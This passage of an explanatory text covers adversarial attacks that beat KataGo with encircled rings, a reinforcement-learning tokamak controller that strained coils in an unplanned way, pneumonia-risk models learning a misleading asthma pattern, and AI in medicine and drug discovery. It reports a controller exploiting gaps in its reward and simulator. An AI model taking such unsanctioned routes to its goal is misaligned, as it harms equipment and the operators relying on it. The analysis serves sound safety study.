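| New program with a transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs made attacks require more computation, and the defended programs usually coped better when they searched more. But a human player would find the new rings almost the same as the old ones and no harder to deal with. The networks seem to have learned to handle particular rings without learning the general idea that a surrounded ring is in danger.

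KataGo has since switched to a transformer network. *Transformers are here*, a notice from AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports that the new network gives significantly stronger analysis. Better analysis of ordinary games doesn't show that the network can withstand a newly trained attacker. Tseng and colleagues' experiment suggests that switching to a transformer won't by itself solve the problem, although they did not rule out that a much deeper one would.

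A match in July 2026 is better evidence of KataGo's ordinary strength. Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* reported that Shin was the first human to defeat KataGo, but Pelrine had done so years earlier with the ring.

According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin Jin-seo started the match with two free stones, worth about 17 points, and had five hours for each game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move. He aimed to protect his lead and keep the game under control. The best human player needed two extra stones to beat KataGo in normal play, while an amateur who knew the trick had beaten a KataGo-based program after giving it nine.

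### Why years of winning did not reveal the weakness

KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it for practice and analysis. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before they did.

Self-play was unlikely to find the attack on rings of stones, because both sides are the same program with the same habits. An idealised form of self-play ends in a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but that depends on each side attacking the other's weaknesses. A copy of KataGo that hasn't learned to attack rings gives the other copy no reason to defend them. The attack also works only at the end, after many moves that would lose against a competent opponent, so a program is unlikely to find it by making small changes to good play. Tseng and colleagues found the same weakness in two types of network, so they suspect that the narrowness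 of self-play training is the cause.

Human opponents didn't test this part of the game either, because they were trying to play well. Suppose a ring decided one ordinary game in 10,000 and KataGo lost all of them. Its overall win rate would fall by only 0.01 percentage points, too little to notice. Yet an attacker who could create a ring in nearly every game would win nearly every game. More ordinary games would not have helped much, because the 3/n rule gives a limit only for the kind of games sampled.

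KataGo's forecasts did not reveal its errors about the rings, because the same network produced both. A user who checked only the moves with uncertain forecasts would have missed those errors.

### Better search or more human rules

Someone who agrees with Sutton can point out that a learning program found the weakness after people had used KataGo for years without noticing it. The attacker that used rings needed about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. On this view, the remedy is to search more widely, for example by training a program against a varied population of opponents instead of copies of itself. Tseng and colleagues recommend trying this, along with methods that find attacks using less computing power. In their nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training the defences.

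Supporters of human-directed design can point to the passing rule, which completely stopped the first attack. A rule like this can remove a fault only after someone has found it, and in this case people knew exactly what had gone wrong and could state when passing was safe. The rule did not stop the attack that used rings, though, and it made KataGo play on long after a game was decided, which annoys human opponents.

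The record in Go supports Sutton's claim about strength, but it gives much less support to the idea that a strong enough system will also be reliable. KataGo could beat any professional in normal play and still miss a danger that a novice can learn to avoid. Training an attacker against such a system is therefore a sensible test before people rely on it, although failing to find an attack would not prove that none exists.

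How much the weakness matters depends largely on who chooses the positions. A player who uses KataGo to review ordinary games will seldom see a large ring, and can ignore a bad suggestion. Players can also adopt AlphaGo Zero's corner openings without its mistakes, because they still use their own judgement in the rest of the game. But a trading program with a similar weakness would face people who could make money by finding it just once.

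## A fusion reactor controller that put coils to an unplanned use

KataGo loses a game when it overlooks a ring, but a learned routine that runs a physical machine can damage the machine. Physicists in Switzerland feared this might happen when a trained network took control of their fusion experiment.

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. Because the nuclei repel one another, physicists heat the fuel to hundreds of millions of degrees, which turns it into plasma, a gas of charged particles. A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped chamber that uses magnetic coils to hold the plasma in place. Plasma that reaches the wall loses heat and damages the chamber, according to Physics World's *AI keeps fusion plasma in check*.

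### Why plasma needs constant correction

Operators have to control the plasma's position, shape and electric current. They often stretch the plasma vertically, because a tall plasma keeps its heat better. But once a tall plasma starts to drift up or down, the drift accelerates. In one test on TCV, a research tokamak at the Swiss university EPFL, the drift could grow at a rate of about 1,400 per second. If that growth is exponential, a drift of 1 millimetre becomes 1 centimetre in about 1.6 milliseconds.

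The controller must work from wire loops and probes that measure the magnetic field around the chamber, because it has no direct measurement of the plasma's outline.

Tracey (2023), in *Magnetic Control of Tokamak Plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, lists the steps in a traditional design. Engineers choose which coils will control each quantity, calculate the coil currents and voltages in advance, and then design and tune a feedback controller for each quantity. These are usually PID (proportional–integral–derivative) controllers, which calculate a correction from the error e, the difference between the target and the measured value:

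correction = P × e + I × (the sum of e over time) + D × (the rate at which e is changing)

Engineers tune each controller's P, I and D values and try to keep the controllers from interfering with one another. A separate program estimates the plasma's outline from the sensor readings. The system usually works well, but a new plasma shape takes a lot of engineering.

### One network for 19 coils

In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues at DeepMind and EPFL replaced these controllers with one neural network. People chose the plasma's outline, position and current, and the network learned in training which voltages to apply to the coils.

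The network trained in a simulator that EPFL had developed over more than 20 years, according to EUROfusion's *EPFL and DeepMind use AI to control plasmas for nuclear fusion*. The simulator calculates the currents in the coils and the shape in which magnetic forces balance the plasma's pressure, but not how heat spreads through the plasma. To prepare the network for conditions the team couldn't predict, they varied the plasma's pressure, electrical resistance and current distribution between practice runs. They also added noise and delays to the simulated sensors. About 5,000 copies of the simulator ran at once, usually for one to three days.

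The reward covered several goals. The program converted the error on each goal into a quality score between 0 and 1, then combined the scores in a way that favoured improving the worst one. One such method is the geometric mean, which is 0.30 for scores of 0.9 and 0.1. Raising the weak score to 0.2 lifts the mean to 0.42, but raising the strong one to 1.0 lifts it only to 0.32. A practice run ended with a large penalty if the plasma crossed a specified limit, such as the maximum coil current, or entered conditions that the simulator was known to represent badly. The penalty for entering those conditions discouraged the network from exploiting the simulator's errors as the Doom player had done.

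Training used two networks. The larger one, the critic, learned to predict future rewards and guided the training of the smaller one, which would control the machine. The controlling network had about 266,000 adjustable numbers. It used 92 measurements and the targets to set 19 coil voltages 10,000 times a second.

On the real tokamak, a conventional controller created each plasma and then handed control to the network, which the team did not adjust further. They considered errors of up to 2 centimetres reasonable for the plasma's outline, and up to 5 kiloamperes for its current. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) errors.

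| Plasma | Outline error | Current error |
|---|---|---|
| Basic test, with changes of position and shape | 0.75 cm | 0.62 kA |
| Nearly twice as tall as it is wide | 1.6 cm | 1.2 kA |
| Shape proposed for ITER, a large reactor under construction in France | 1.4 cm | 2.6 kA |
| D-shaped cross-section facing backwards | 1.3 cm | 3.5 kA |
| "Snowflake", which spreads exhaust over more of the wall | 0.65 cm | 0.50 kA |

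All five met the aim, although the method for reconstructing the outline is accurate only to about 1 centimetre. The network also held two separate plasmas in the chamber for a fifth of a second. Degrave and colleagues think conventional methods could probably do this too, but only with a lot of work.

Leaving choices to the network sometimes helped. When the team specified only the plasma's position and current, the network produced a squat plasma that nobody had asked for and that doesn't have the vertical instability.

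### The strategy that strained the machine

Martin Riedmiller, a team leader at DeepMind, described another unplanned strategy on the podcast TalkRL. An early controller kept the plasma stable for two seconds with coils that the EPFL physicists used for a different purpose. The physicists were surprised that this worked at all. But it put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine, and they asked the team not to do this again because they feared that something would eventually break.

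The strain arises because a magnetic field pushes on any wire that carries a current across it. The force equals the field strength times the current times the length of the wire. In a field of 1 tesla, the force on each metre of a wire carrying 1,000 amperes is 1,000 newtons, roughly the weight of a 100-kilogram person. Engineers build each coil's supports for the forces they expect from its normal use.

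Riedmiller recalled adding a constraint, "Do not use the coils in that way", after which the controller found a different strategy. Dharna and colleagues say the team did this by removing the coils from the controller's options and retraining it. The coils aren't identified in either account, and the published controllers could command all 19 control coils except in the test with two plasmas, so it isn't clear which coils stayed off limits.

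The evidence for the strain is mainly Riedmiller's recollection, and he did not report any damage. Degrave and colleagues describe several unexpected behaviours in their paper, but not this one. Freethink's *First AI controls plasma inside fusion reactor* does quote Federico Felici of EPFL as saying that the network made the expected plasma but used the magnets "in a completely different way".

The early controller met the goal the human team had set, as the team measured it, but the reward didn't account for strain. The simulator modeled the coils as electrical circuits and left out the supports, which could bend or crack, so more training would not have revealed the problem. Unlike Thompson's evolved circuit, which exploited real physical effects, this controller failed to account for one that its simulator lacked.

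Dharna and colleagues conclude that the most critical safety failures often come from assumptions that people forget to write down. Riedmiller's account suggests that poor communication also contributed, since he said the controller's designers did not know about the limit. The physicists knew, but traditional design had probably never required them to state it as a rule. Traditional design starts by choosing the coils for each job, and an engineer who knew the machine would leave out unsuitable ones. The learned controller made that step unnecessary, which also removed the protection it provided.

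The researchers deliberately left the means open. Degrave and colleagues argue that a well-designed reward should be "minimally specified" to give the learning algorithm as much flexibility as possible. Riedmiller said that the strange strategy gave the physicists a new insight. Forbidding every unwanted use of the coils would have prevented the strain, but the physicists might never have had that insight.

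### Forbidding, charging and reviewing

The team responded by forbidding the action. A ban is reliable when engineers enforce it outside the network, because a network with no connection to a coil cannot use it. But, like KataGo's passing rule, a ban stops only faults that people have already found. Retraining produces another strategy, which may strain a different part.

Simple bans also handle combinations badly. Two parallel coils push or pull on each other with a force proportional to the product of their currents. Suppose their supports can withstand a product of up to 10, in arbitrary units. Limiting each current to 3 keeps the product at 9 or below, but rules out currents of 1 and 8, which would also be safe. Limiting each to 5 allows a product of 25, which is more than the supports can withstand.

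A penalty for strain would deal with combinations better, because the program could calculate the total force and subtract points for it, but it is hard to decide how many points to subtract. In the team's scoring system, one second of perfect control earns 100 points. If a harmful strategy raises the score from 80 to 90 and the strain penalty is 5 points, training will still favour that strategy. A penalty of 15 points would reverse the choice, but too high a penalty could make the controller avoid forces that the machine can easily bear. Metal fatigue is another problem because it builds up over many uses, as the Comet accidents showed, while a practice run lasted no more than a second.

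Training penalties work well for faults that engineers already understand. TCV's power supplies sometimes stick at zero when a coil's current changes direction. Degrave and colleagues penalised currents near zero, and the network learned to apply more voltage as it reversed the current.

A penalty in training doesn't guarantee good behaviour on the real machine. Degrave and colleagues acknowledge that their controllers could still cause a disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma. For tokamaks that cannot tolerate disruptions, they recommend a simpler backup controller or an automatic safety cut-off. A cut-off triggered by strain sensors would work even if the strain came from a strategy nobody had foreseen. But it would miss any harm the sensors didn't measure, and shutting off the coils abruptly could itself cause a disruption.

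Expert review could have caught the problem before the experiment. The EPFL physicists recognised the danger after the real run, so they would probably have recognised it in a graph of the simulated coil currents. But they could only have reviewed situations that someone had simulated. Tracey describes the learned controller as a "black-box agent", whereas the settings of a traditional controller usually have a clear relation to its performance. A two-second run contains 380,000 coil voltages, so without software to look for brief spikes, a reviewer could easily miss one. Experts may also reject a strategy just because it is unfamiliar, as some Go players did when they took AlphaGo's 37th move for a mistake.

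Review is better than bans or penalties for finding a missing limit, because those work only after someone has thought of the limit. Once reviewers have found one, engineers can enforce it automatically instead of relying on people to notice every violation.

### Learned plasma control in 2025 and 2026

Learned control has since spread to other machines. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) reports the first use of learned magnetic control on DIII-D, a larger tokamak in San Diego. The network sends commands to 18 coils 4,000 times a second, without first reconstructing the plasma's outline. To avoid disrupting other researchers' experiments, the team tested it at the end of them.

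In one early test, the plasma was heated more than in the training case. The network kept the plasma's centre in place, but the outer edge moved much closer to the wall. Subbotin and colleagues then trained new controllers on a wide range of fixed temperature and density profiles. These generally kept the outline within 1.5 centimetres of the target and the centre within 1 centimetre. Their vertical error was larger, about 4 centimetres, at the X-point, where the plasma's magnetic boundary crosses itself.

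For future power plants, the team proposes defining a strict range of normal operation and treating anything outside it as a failure that triggers the machine's protection systems. This would help with distribution shift, including unfamiliar levels of heating. It might not have caught the strain on TCV, where the plasma was behaving as intended. The reward on DIII-D also consisted entirely of distances from the target outline, centre and X-point, so using the coils more gently did not in itself increase it.

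Researchers have also started to combine separate learned systems. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (2025) introduces PACMAN, a common framework for machine-learning controllers, most of which had been stand-alone demonstrations. Nuclear News' *PPPL develops framework for unifying tokamak ML control models* (2026) reports that PACMAN's developers have tested it on DIII-D. Limits on total force matter more when controllers are combined, since two controllers could each stay within their own limits and still strain the machine together. Other groups are working on the EXL-50U tokamak in China. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) covers control of the plasma's height, and *State-Space Model-Enabled Reinforcement Learning for Magnetic Configuration Control on EXL-50U* (2026) covers control of its magnetic configuration.

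It is harder to know how such controllers would behave on ITER. Ghim Young-chul of the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology told Physics World that superconducting coils respond with a delay that TCV's copper coils don't have. *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning* (Choi, Nam and Seo, November 2026) tested a controller in a simulated plasma of ITER's size. The controller adjusts the plasma's current, heating and height to reach targets for stored energy and for the safety factor, a measure of how the magnetic field twists, which affects stability.

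Choi and colleagues limited the controller to setting the current between 10 and 16 million amperes and changing it by at most 0.05 million every half-second, so crossing the full range takes at least a minute. They also gave the controller false readings of the stored energy and changed the simulator's physics, and found that it still responded appropriately. But a controller that steers a false reading to its target leaves the true value wrong, so a plant would need another way to detect a faulty sensor. The simulation also leaves out the physical behaviour of the coils and their lower-level controllers, so it couldn't reveal a problem like the one on TCV.

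Tests on real machines remain expensive and risky. 新浪科技's *不上真机，如何评测等离子体控制器？* (December 2026) reported that researchers at the University of Hong Kong and Carnegie Mellon University had proposed RL4F, a benchmark for plasma controllers based on offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded data instead of new trials. This avoids putting a tokamak at risk, but recordings can't show what would have happened after a command that no operator gave. Checking whether an unfamiliar use of the coils is safe would still require a simulator that includes the mechanical forces, or a carefully limited trial on the machine.

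## Medical predictions used before they are explained

The EPFL physicists could ask for another strategy when they distrusted how a controller used the coils. Doctors often have nothing better to offer, so they have long used treatments that work for unknown reasons. Aspirin dates from 1897, but patients took it for more than 70 years without a good account of how it works. In 1971 the pharmacologist John Vane showed that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, which contribute to pain and fever. Zittrain, in *Intellectual Debt*, dates the explanation to 1995, when further work showed how aspirin disables the enzyme that makes prostaglandins.

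Doctors have also prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for more than half a century, and researchers are still unsure why it steadies people's moods. The harmful dose is not far above the useful one, but doctors can manage this risk without knowing how lithium works by regularly measuring its level in a patient's blood.

The US Food and Drug Administration approves a drug when its maker shows that it is safe for its intended use and provides evidence of benefit from well-controlled trials. The maker doesn't have to know how the drug works, but if nobody knows, the maker has to state that on the label. Zittrain gives the example of Provigil, a drug that keeps people awake, whose label includes this statement.

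A randomized trial can show that a drug works even if nobody can explain how. Researchers decide by chance which patients get the drug, so the groups should be alike in everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. If the treated group does better, the drug is the likely reason. Developers usually use a weaker test for models that predict which patients will die, comparing the predictions with old records. In one well-known case, a neural network did very well on that test but could have endangered patients.

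### A network that predicted deaths from pneumonia

In the 1990s, American researchers wanted to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home, which is cheaper and usually more comfortable. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) used the records of 14,199 adults from 78 hospitals, about 11 per cent of whom had died. The records gave 46 facts about each patient, such as age, breathing rate and whether they had asthma. The team built eight models from 9,847 of these records and tested them on the other 4,352.

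One was a neural network with about 600 weights, tiny by today's standards. Cooper and colleagues already considered it a weakness that it was hard to see what the network had learned or to add medical knowledge missing from the records.

How much more accurate the network was depends on the records and the measure. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) uses AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On one set of pneumonia records, the network scored 0.86 and logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted risk factors, scored 0.77. On the 14,199 patients, the network led by only about 0.02.

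Cooper and colleagues took the patients each model rated safest and counted how many had died. Among the safest 30 per cent, fewer than 1.5 per cent had died, whichever model was used. The models' error rates stayed within one percentage point of each other whether the group was the safest 10 per cent of patients or the safest 60 per cent. The team estimated that proving a real difference between logistic regression and any other model would take at least 27,000 patients, and in one comparison 2.6 million.

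Another of the eight methods learned rules that people could read. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that it produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. The doctors on the project considered asthma a serious danger for these patients, but they decided that the pattern was probably real. People with asthma watch their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals often sent them straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

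Suppose, using invented numbers, that with ordinary care 15 in 100 pneumonia patients with asthma would die, compared with 11 in 100 other patients, and that intensive care cuts the 15 to 6. If the asthma patients receive intensive care, the records will show 6 deaths per 100 with asthma and 11 without. A model that learned this pattern would describe the records correctly. But if a hospital sent asthma patients home because of their low risk scores, they would lose the care that had kept those scores low, and 15 or more in 100 might die.

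The accuracy test couldn't reveal the problem because the test patients came from the same hospitals and had received the same kind of care. A model that correctly rated asthma as dangerous would have scored worse. Doctors would themselves cause a distribution shift by acting on the predictions.

Cooper and colleagues had recognised the general risk. They had records only of hospital patients, so they had to assume that anyone very unlikely to die in hospital would also be very unlikely to die at home. Sending patients home at random would test this assumption but would be unethical. They suggested instead giving the model's predictions to a randomly chosen group of doctors and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients.

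Even that trial might miss a problem confined to asthma patients. Suppose each group of doctors treats 2,000 patients, 100 of them with asthma, and the model's advice raises deaths among those 100 from 6 to 15. With about 215 deaths expected in each group, chance commonly moves the total by 14 or more, so nine extra deaths would not stand out unless someone counted the asthma patients separately.

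The team assumed that the network had learned the asthma pattern too. They could have fixed that, for example by retraining it without asthma patients. According to Caruana and colleagues, they gave up the network because they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. For instance, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive unusually careful treatment, so the network might rate them as safe to send home. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same asthma pattern, but they could correct it by changing one number.

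### What a readable model found in the same records

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a newer kind of readable model, a generalised additive model with a few added pairs. The model has a separate curve for each fact about a patient, plus terms for some combinations, such as age and cancer. It reads a number from each curve and adds them to a baseline:

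score = baseline + f(age) + f(asthma) + f(temperature) + … + the pair terms

The predicted risk is 1/(1 + e^(−score)). A baseline score of −2.2 corresponds to a risk of about 10 per cent. Being 86 years old adds about 0.35 to the score, and a fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1. A patient with both, and nothing else unusual, scores about −0.85, a risk of about 30 per cent. If asthma lowered the score by 0.3 (another invented figure), the risk would fall to 24 per cent, and a doctor could see which term had lowered it.

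| Method | AUC on the test patients |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest, which averages many decision trees | 0.846 |
| LogitBoost, which adds simple models one after another | 0.849 |
| Additive model without pairs | 0.854 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 |

The readable model did best of these five, and Caruana describes it as being as accurate as the best networks from the 1990s. It had learned that asthma lowers risk, as everyone expected. It had also learned that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lower risk, and Caruana adds heart disease. The researchers suspect that these patients, like those with asthma, do better because they get care sooner and get more of it. Nobody had noticed these patterns in the 1990s because the rule-learning program had not turned them into rules. Caruana believes the old network had learned about chest pain and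 heart disease too. If so, the team had been right to worry that it contained other patterns they didn't know about.

The curves also revealed faults in the data. The heart rate curve had a strange flat stretch, and the researchers discovered that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120 beats a minute. The database listed zero for anyone whose rate was normal or missing.

Even when a model is readable, doctors still have to find and correct its errors. They can set the asthma term to zero or make it positive, but they can't work out from the records how large it should be, since the records contain little about asthma patients who went without prompt care. Deleting asthma from the data before training may not help, because a model can pick up some of the same pattern from related facts such as wheezing. Caruana recommends keeping such facts in the data and editing the finished model.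 The doctors questioned the asthma rule because it contradicted what they knew, and they might have accepted a misleading pattern that agreed with their expectations.

### Intellectual debt

The pneumonia team refused to use answers they couldn't explain. In a 2019 essay, Zittrain compared the intellectual debt that comes from accepting such answers to technical debt, the later problems programmers create when they patch software quickly instead of redesigning it. In 2012, a routine patch at the Royal Bank of Scotland left millions of customers unable to withdraw money or make payments. The bank took days to fix the problem.

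Zittrain accepts some intellectual debt, and thinks only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because nobody knew how it worked. But he worries that people can't predict how an unexplained system will handle unusual cases, including cases constructed on purpose. Researchers have fooled programs that classify skin lesions as benign or malignant by slightly altering the images. Zittrain points out that someone might do this for money, because a false diagnosis can trigger an insurance payment.

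Another worry is that unexplained systems will interact. Zittrain gives the example of two Amazon booksellers who set prices by formula for the same used book about flies. One set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other set its price at 1.27059 times the first's. Each rule made sense for its owner, but together they multiplied the price by about 1.27 each round. When a biologist's student came across the book, the lower price was roughly 1.7 million dollars. At one round a day, a 50-dollar book would pass that price in about six weeks. Both formulas were simple enough to work out from a few days of prices, but nobody could work out the behavior of two large neural networks so easily.

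Medicine already has this problem with drug interactions. Ten drugs make 45 pairs, and 100 drugs make 4,950. Including larger combinations, ten drugs can be taken together in 1,013 ways. Nobody can run a trial of every combination, and Zittrain notes that people discover many harmful interactions after the drugs are on sale. Knowing the mechanism reduces the work, because a pharmacologist who knows that two drugs compete for the same liver enzyme can predict trouble before any patient takes both.

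A predictive model can mislead later models by changing the records they are trained on. Suppose a hospital corrects its pneumonia model so that it rates asthma patients as high-risk. Doctors treat these patients intensively, and most survive. A second model, trained on the new records, then learns that asthma is harmless, and the better the first model worked, the more strongly the second learns this. Both developers could report excellent accuracy, and neither would be responsible for the error.

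Zittrain also fears that companies will hold most of the useful data and be content with unexplained answers, while the academics who might explain those answers never see them. He proposes a public "balance sheet" of where people rely on unexplained results, and independent access to hidden data and algorithms once enough people depend on them. The balance sheet would have to be selective, because nobody can calculate the size of an intellectual debt in advance and some of it does little harm. For example, doctors don't fully know how lithium works, but they have managed its risks for decades with blood tests.

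### The dispute between London and Rudin

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that good test results can justify using an opaque medical tool. Engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they know nearly all the relevant causes, but doctors know far fewer, and their explanations have often been wrong. For decades surgeons treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as they could, on the theory that this would stop the cancer from returning, until trials showed the theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, hoping to prevent it. They stopped the trial early because those people were getting more cancer and dying more often than the comparison group.

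London concludes that careful testing deserves more trust than a plausible explanation, and that choosing a less accurate tool because people can understand how it works will harm patients whose illness the better tool would have caught. As conditions for using these tools, he says regulators should limit each one to the exact task it was tested for. Developers should test it on varied groups of patients, compare it with current care in a prospective trial, and keep checking it afterwards.

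The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin doubts that patients have to give up accuracy to get predictions that people can understand. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well when the data consist of meaningful measurements. When Rudin helped to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the methods' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed set of data. But because the team could understand the results, they found errors in the data and improved their predictions by much more than that.

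Rudin's best-known example comes from criminal justice. American courts use COMPAS, a commercial program, to predict from more than 130 facts whether someone will be arrested again. A model with three rules about age and past crimes is equally accurate. Longer forms are also more likely to contain errors. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

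Developers often respond to demands for openness by adding a second program that explains the first one's outputs. Rudin rejects this because the second program can only approximate the first. If the two agree 90 per cent of the time, the explanation is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user can't tell which one. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even an approximation can help doctors understand a tool and make more accurate decisions with it.

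London has discussed the pneumonia case and largely agrees with Caruana about what went wrong. Both point out that the asthma pattern is correct for some purposes. An insurer forecasting deaths under normal care should rate asthma patients as low-risk. The mistake would have been to use that forecast to decide who needed care. London's conditions would have prevented hospitals from using the network, because nobody had tested it for that decision.

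His conditions would have helped less in finding the patients at risk. Anyone who knew that the records covered only hospital patients could have seen a general problem, as Cooper and colleagues did. They learned which patients it affected from the readable rule. A trial that nobody designed with asthma in mind could have missed those patients, as the invented trial above suggests.

Rudin's position looks strong in this case today because a readable model now matches the network, but it was harder to defend in the 1990s. On the records where the network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77, choosing the readable method meant ranking about nine more of every 100 pairs of patients in the wrong order. Cooper (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, later argued for seeking the highest possible predictive performance. Rudin accepted that some high-stakes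 decision might require a black box but had not come across such a decision.

The pneumonia records suited readable models unusually well because each of the 46 facts, unlike a single pixel of an X-ray, meant something to a doctor by itself. Most of the opaque tools that doctors now use work on images. Rudin thinks developers can build some readability into image models without losing accuracy, but agrees that readability is harder even to define for images.

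### Opaque tools in the clinic

Breast screening has produced some of the best evidence for London's view. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with a deep-learning program. The program rated each scan for risk and marked suspicious areas, then one radiologist read the low-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones. In results published in 2025, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the program and 5.0 without it. The rate of false alarms was about the same, and radiologists using the program did 44 per cent fewer readings.

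Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, since some would never have caused harm. The researchers also counted cancers found between screenings, which are often dangerous ones that a reader missed. In early 2026 they reported 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with the program and 1.76 without it, which was enough to show that the new method was no worse.

The trial got this result without anyone having to explain how the program reads a scan. It tested the decision that the program would affect, which the pneumonia team never did with their network. It also measured how the program and radiologist performed together, so it accounted for doctors who ignored good advice or followed bad advice. But an average over 100,000 women could still hide a weakness in a small group, just as average accuracy hid the asthma problem.

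Relying on a tool can also make people worse at checking it. Researchers at four Polish clinics studied doctors who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies, which are examinations of the bowel. When these doctors worked without the AI, they found precancerous growths in 22.4 per cent of patients, down from 28.4 per cent before they began using it. The 2025 study compared two periods, so other changes between them may explain the drop. If the AI was the cause, the result supports Zittrain's warning that answers become harder to check once people have stopped doing the work themselves.

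### Antibiotics that a model picked

In drug discovery, people can use an opaque model with much less risk because they can test what it finds without relying on the model again. Stokes, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *A deep learning approach to antibiotic discovery*, trained a neural network to predict which molecules would stop *E. coli* from growing. *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance in Pediatrics* lists 2,335 training molecules. The team then used the network to score libraries of other chemicals and looked for high-scoring molecules that didn't resemble known antibiotics.

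One of the network's picks, which the team named halicin, was a compound that other researchers had intended for diabetes. It killed a wide range of bacteria in the laboratory and cured mice of infections, including one caused by a strain of *Acinetobacter baumannii* that resisted every standard antibiotic. The researchers also used the network to search more than 107 million molecules in an online database. They tested 23 of its suggestions, and eight worked. That would be a very poor record for a diagnostic tool, but here each wrong prediction led only to an unsuccessful laboratory test.

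The network had learned from structures and growth results, so its score did not explain why halicin should work. The researchers used experiments to find out how it does. Bacteria pump protons out through their membranes, making the outside more acidic than the inside, and get energy from the protons that flow back in. According to *Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Discovery of Drugs*, halicin destroys this difference in acidity. *The Delivery of the Novel Drug 'Halicin' Using Electrospun Fibers* lists other clues, including lower activity in the genes bacteria use for movement. It also reports that halicin fails against *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* because too little gets through the membrane.

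Bacteria can develop resistance to halicin despite its unusual mechanism. In *Safety and efficacy evaluation of halicin as an effective drug*, researchers exposed *Staphylococcus aureus* to low doses for 90 days, after which it took eight times as much halicin to stop the bacteria from growing. The resistant bacteria had 18 small genetic changes, including one in a gene involved in resistance to metronidazole, an older drug. A doctor would want to know about such a link before giving a patient one drug after the other.

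AI systems now also design antibiotics that are not in any chemical library. In *A generative deep learning approach to de novo antibiotic design*, Krishnan, Anahtar and colleagues (2025) report new compounds that worked in animals against drug-resistant gonorrhoea and *S. aureus*, and that attack bacteria in distinct ways.

In another 2025 project, AI helped explain how a drug works. *Discovery and artificial intelligence-guided mechanistic elucidation of a narrow-spectrum antibiotic* describes how researchers tested 10,747 molecules in the laboratory and found enterololin, which acts against a type of *E. coli* associated with inflammatory bowel disease. They then used a program called DiffDock, which predicted that the drug attaches to LolCDE, a group of proteins that bacteria use to move fatty proteins towards their outer membrane.

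DiffDock is itself a trained network, so the researchers tested its prediction in experiments described in MIT CSAIL's *AI maps how a new antibiotic targets gut bacteria*. They grew bacteria that could survive the drug and found that their mutations were in the genes for LolCDE. They also measured which genes the drug switched on or off, and separately reduced the bacteria's supply of the suspected target. All the results pointed to the same transport system. If DiffDock had been wrong, the survivors' mutations would probably have been in other genes.

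## Physics experiments designed by search programs

The researchers who found halicin had to run experiments to learn how it killed bacteria, because their network gave them only a score. Physicists who let a program design an experiment, by contrast, can see every mirror and crystal in the design and know the equations that govern each one. Even so, they have needed anything from a few days to many months to understand why some designs work, and many designs remain unexplained.

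### A search through tabletop optics

In 2014 Mario Krenn, then a PhD student in Vienna, wanted new ways to entangle photons, the particles of light. Entangled photons share one quantum state, so measuring one affects what physicists can predict about the other. Krenn used colour to explain this to Dharna and colleagues. In two-dimensional entanglement, both photons turn out red or both turn out green, though neither has a definite colour before measurement. With a third dimension, both can also turn out blue. The experiments used orbital angular momentum, which describes how a light wave twists as it travels, rather than colour.

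*Automated Search for new Quantum Experiments* (Krenn, Malik and colleagues, 2015) describes the program, named Melvin. It could use parts found in an optics laboratory, such as mirrors, prisms, holograms and beam splitters, which split light between two paths. Each design began with two crystals that turn laser light into pairs of photons. Melvin placed parts at random on six light paths, which allowed about 10¹⁵ arrangements. It then calculated the resulting quantum state and checked whether it was entangled in the way the researchers wanted. If so, Melvin removed unnecessary parts and reported the design.

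Melvin could also add a successful design to the toolbox and reuse it as a single part. The team measured how much this helped on a different task, in which a photon had to step through a cycle of states and return to the first. Without the growing toolbox, Melvin found neither a three-step nor an eight-step cycle in 250 hours of searching. With it, Melvin found the three-step cycle in 90 minutes on average and the eight-step cycle in about three and a half hours.

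On the entanglement task, Melvin ran for about 150 hours on a notebook computer and found 51 experiments, each for a different kind of entangled state. It sometimes used parts in unusual ways. The toolbox had no filters for dimming a beam, for example, so some designs used a beam splitter to discard half the light.

### Where the tenth dimension came from

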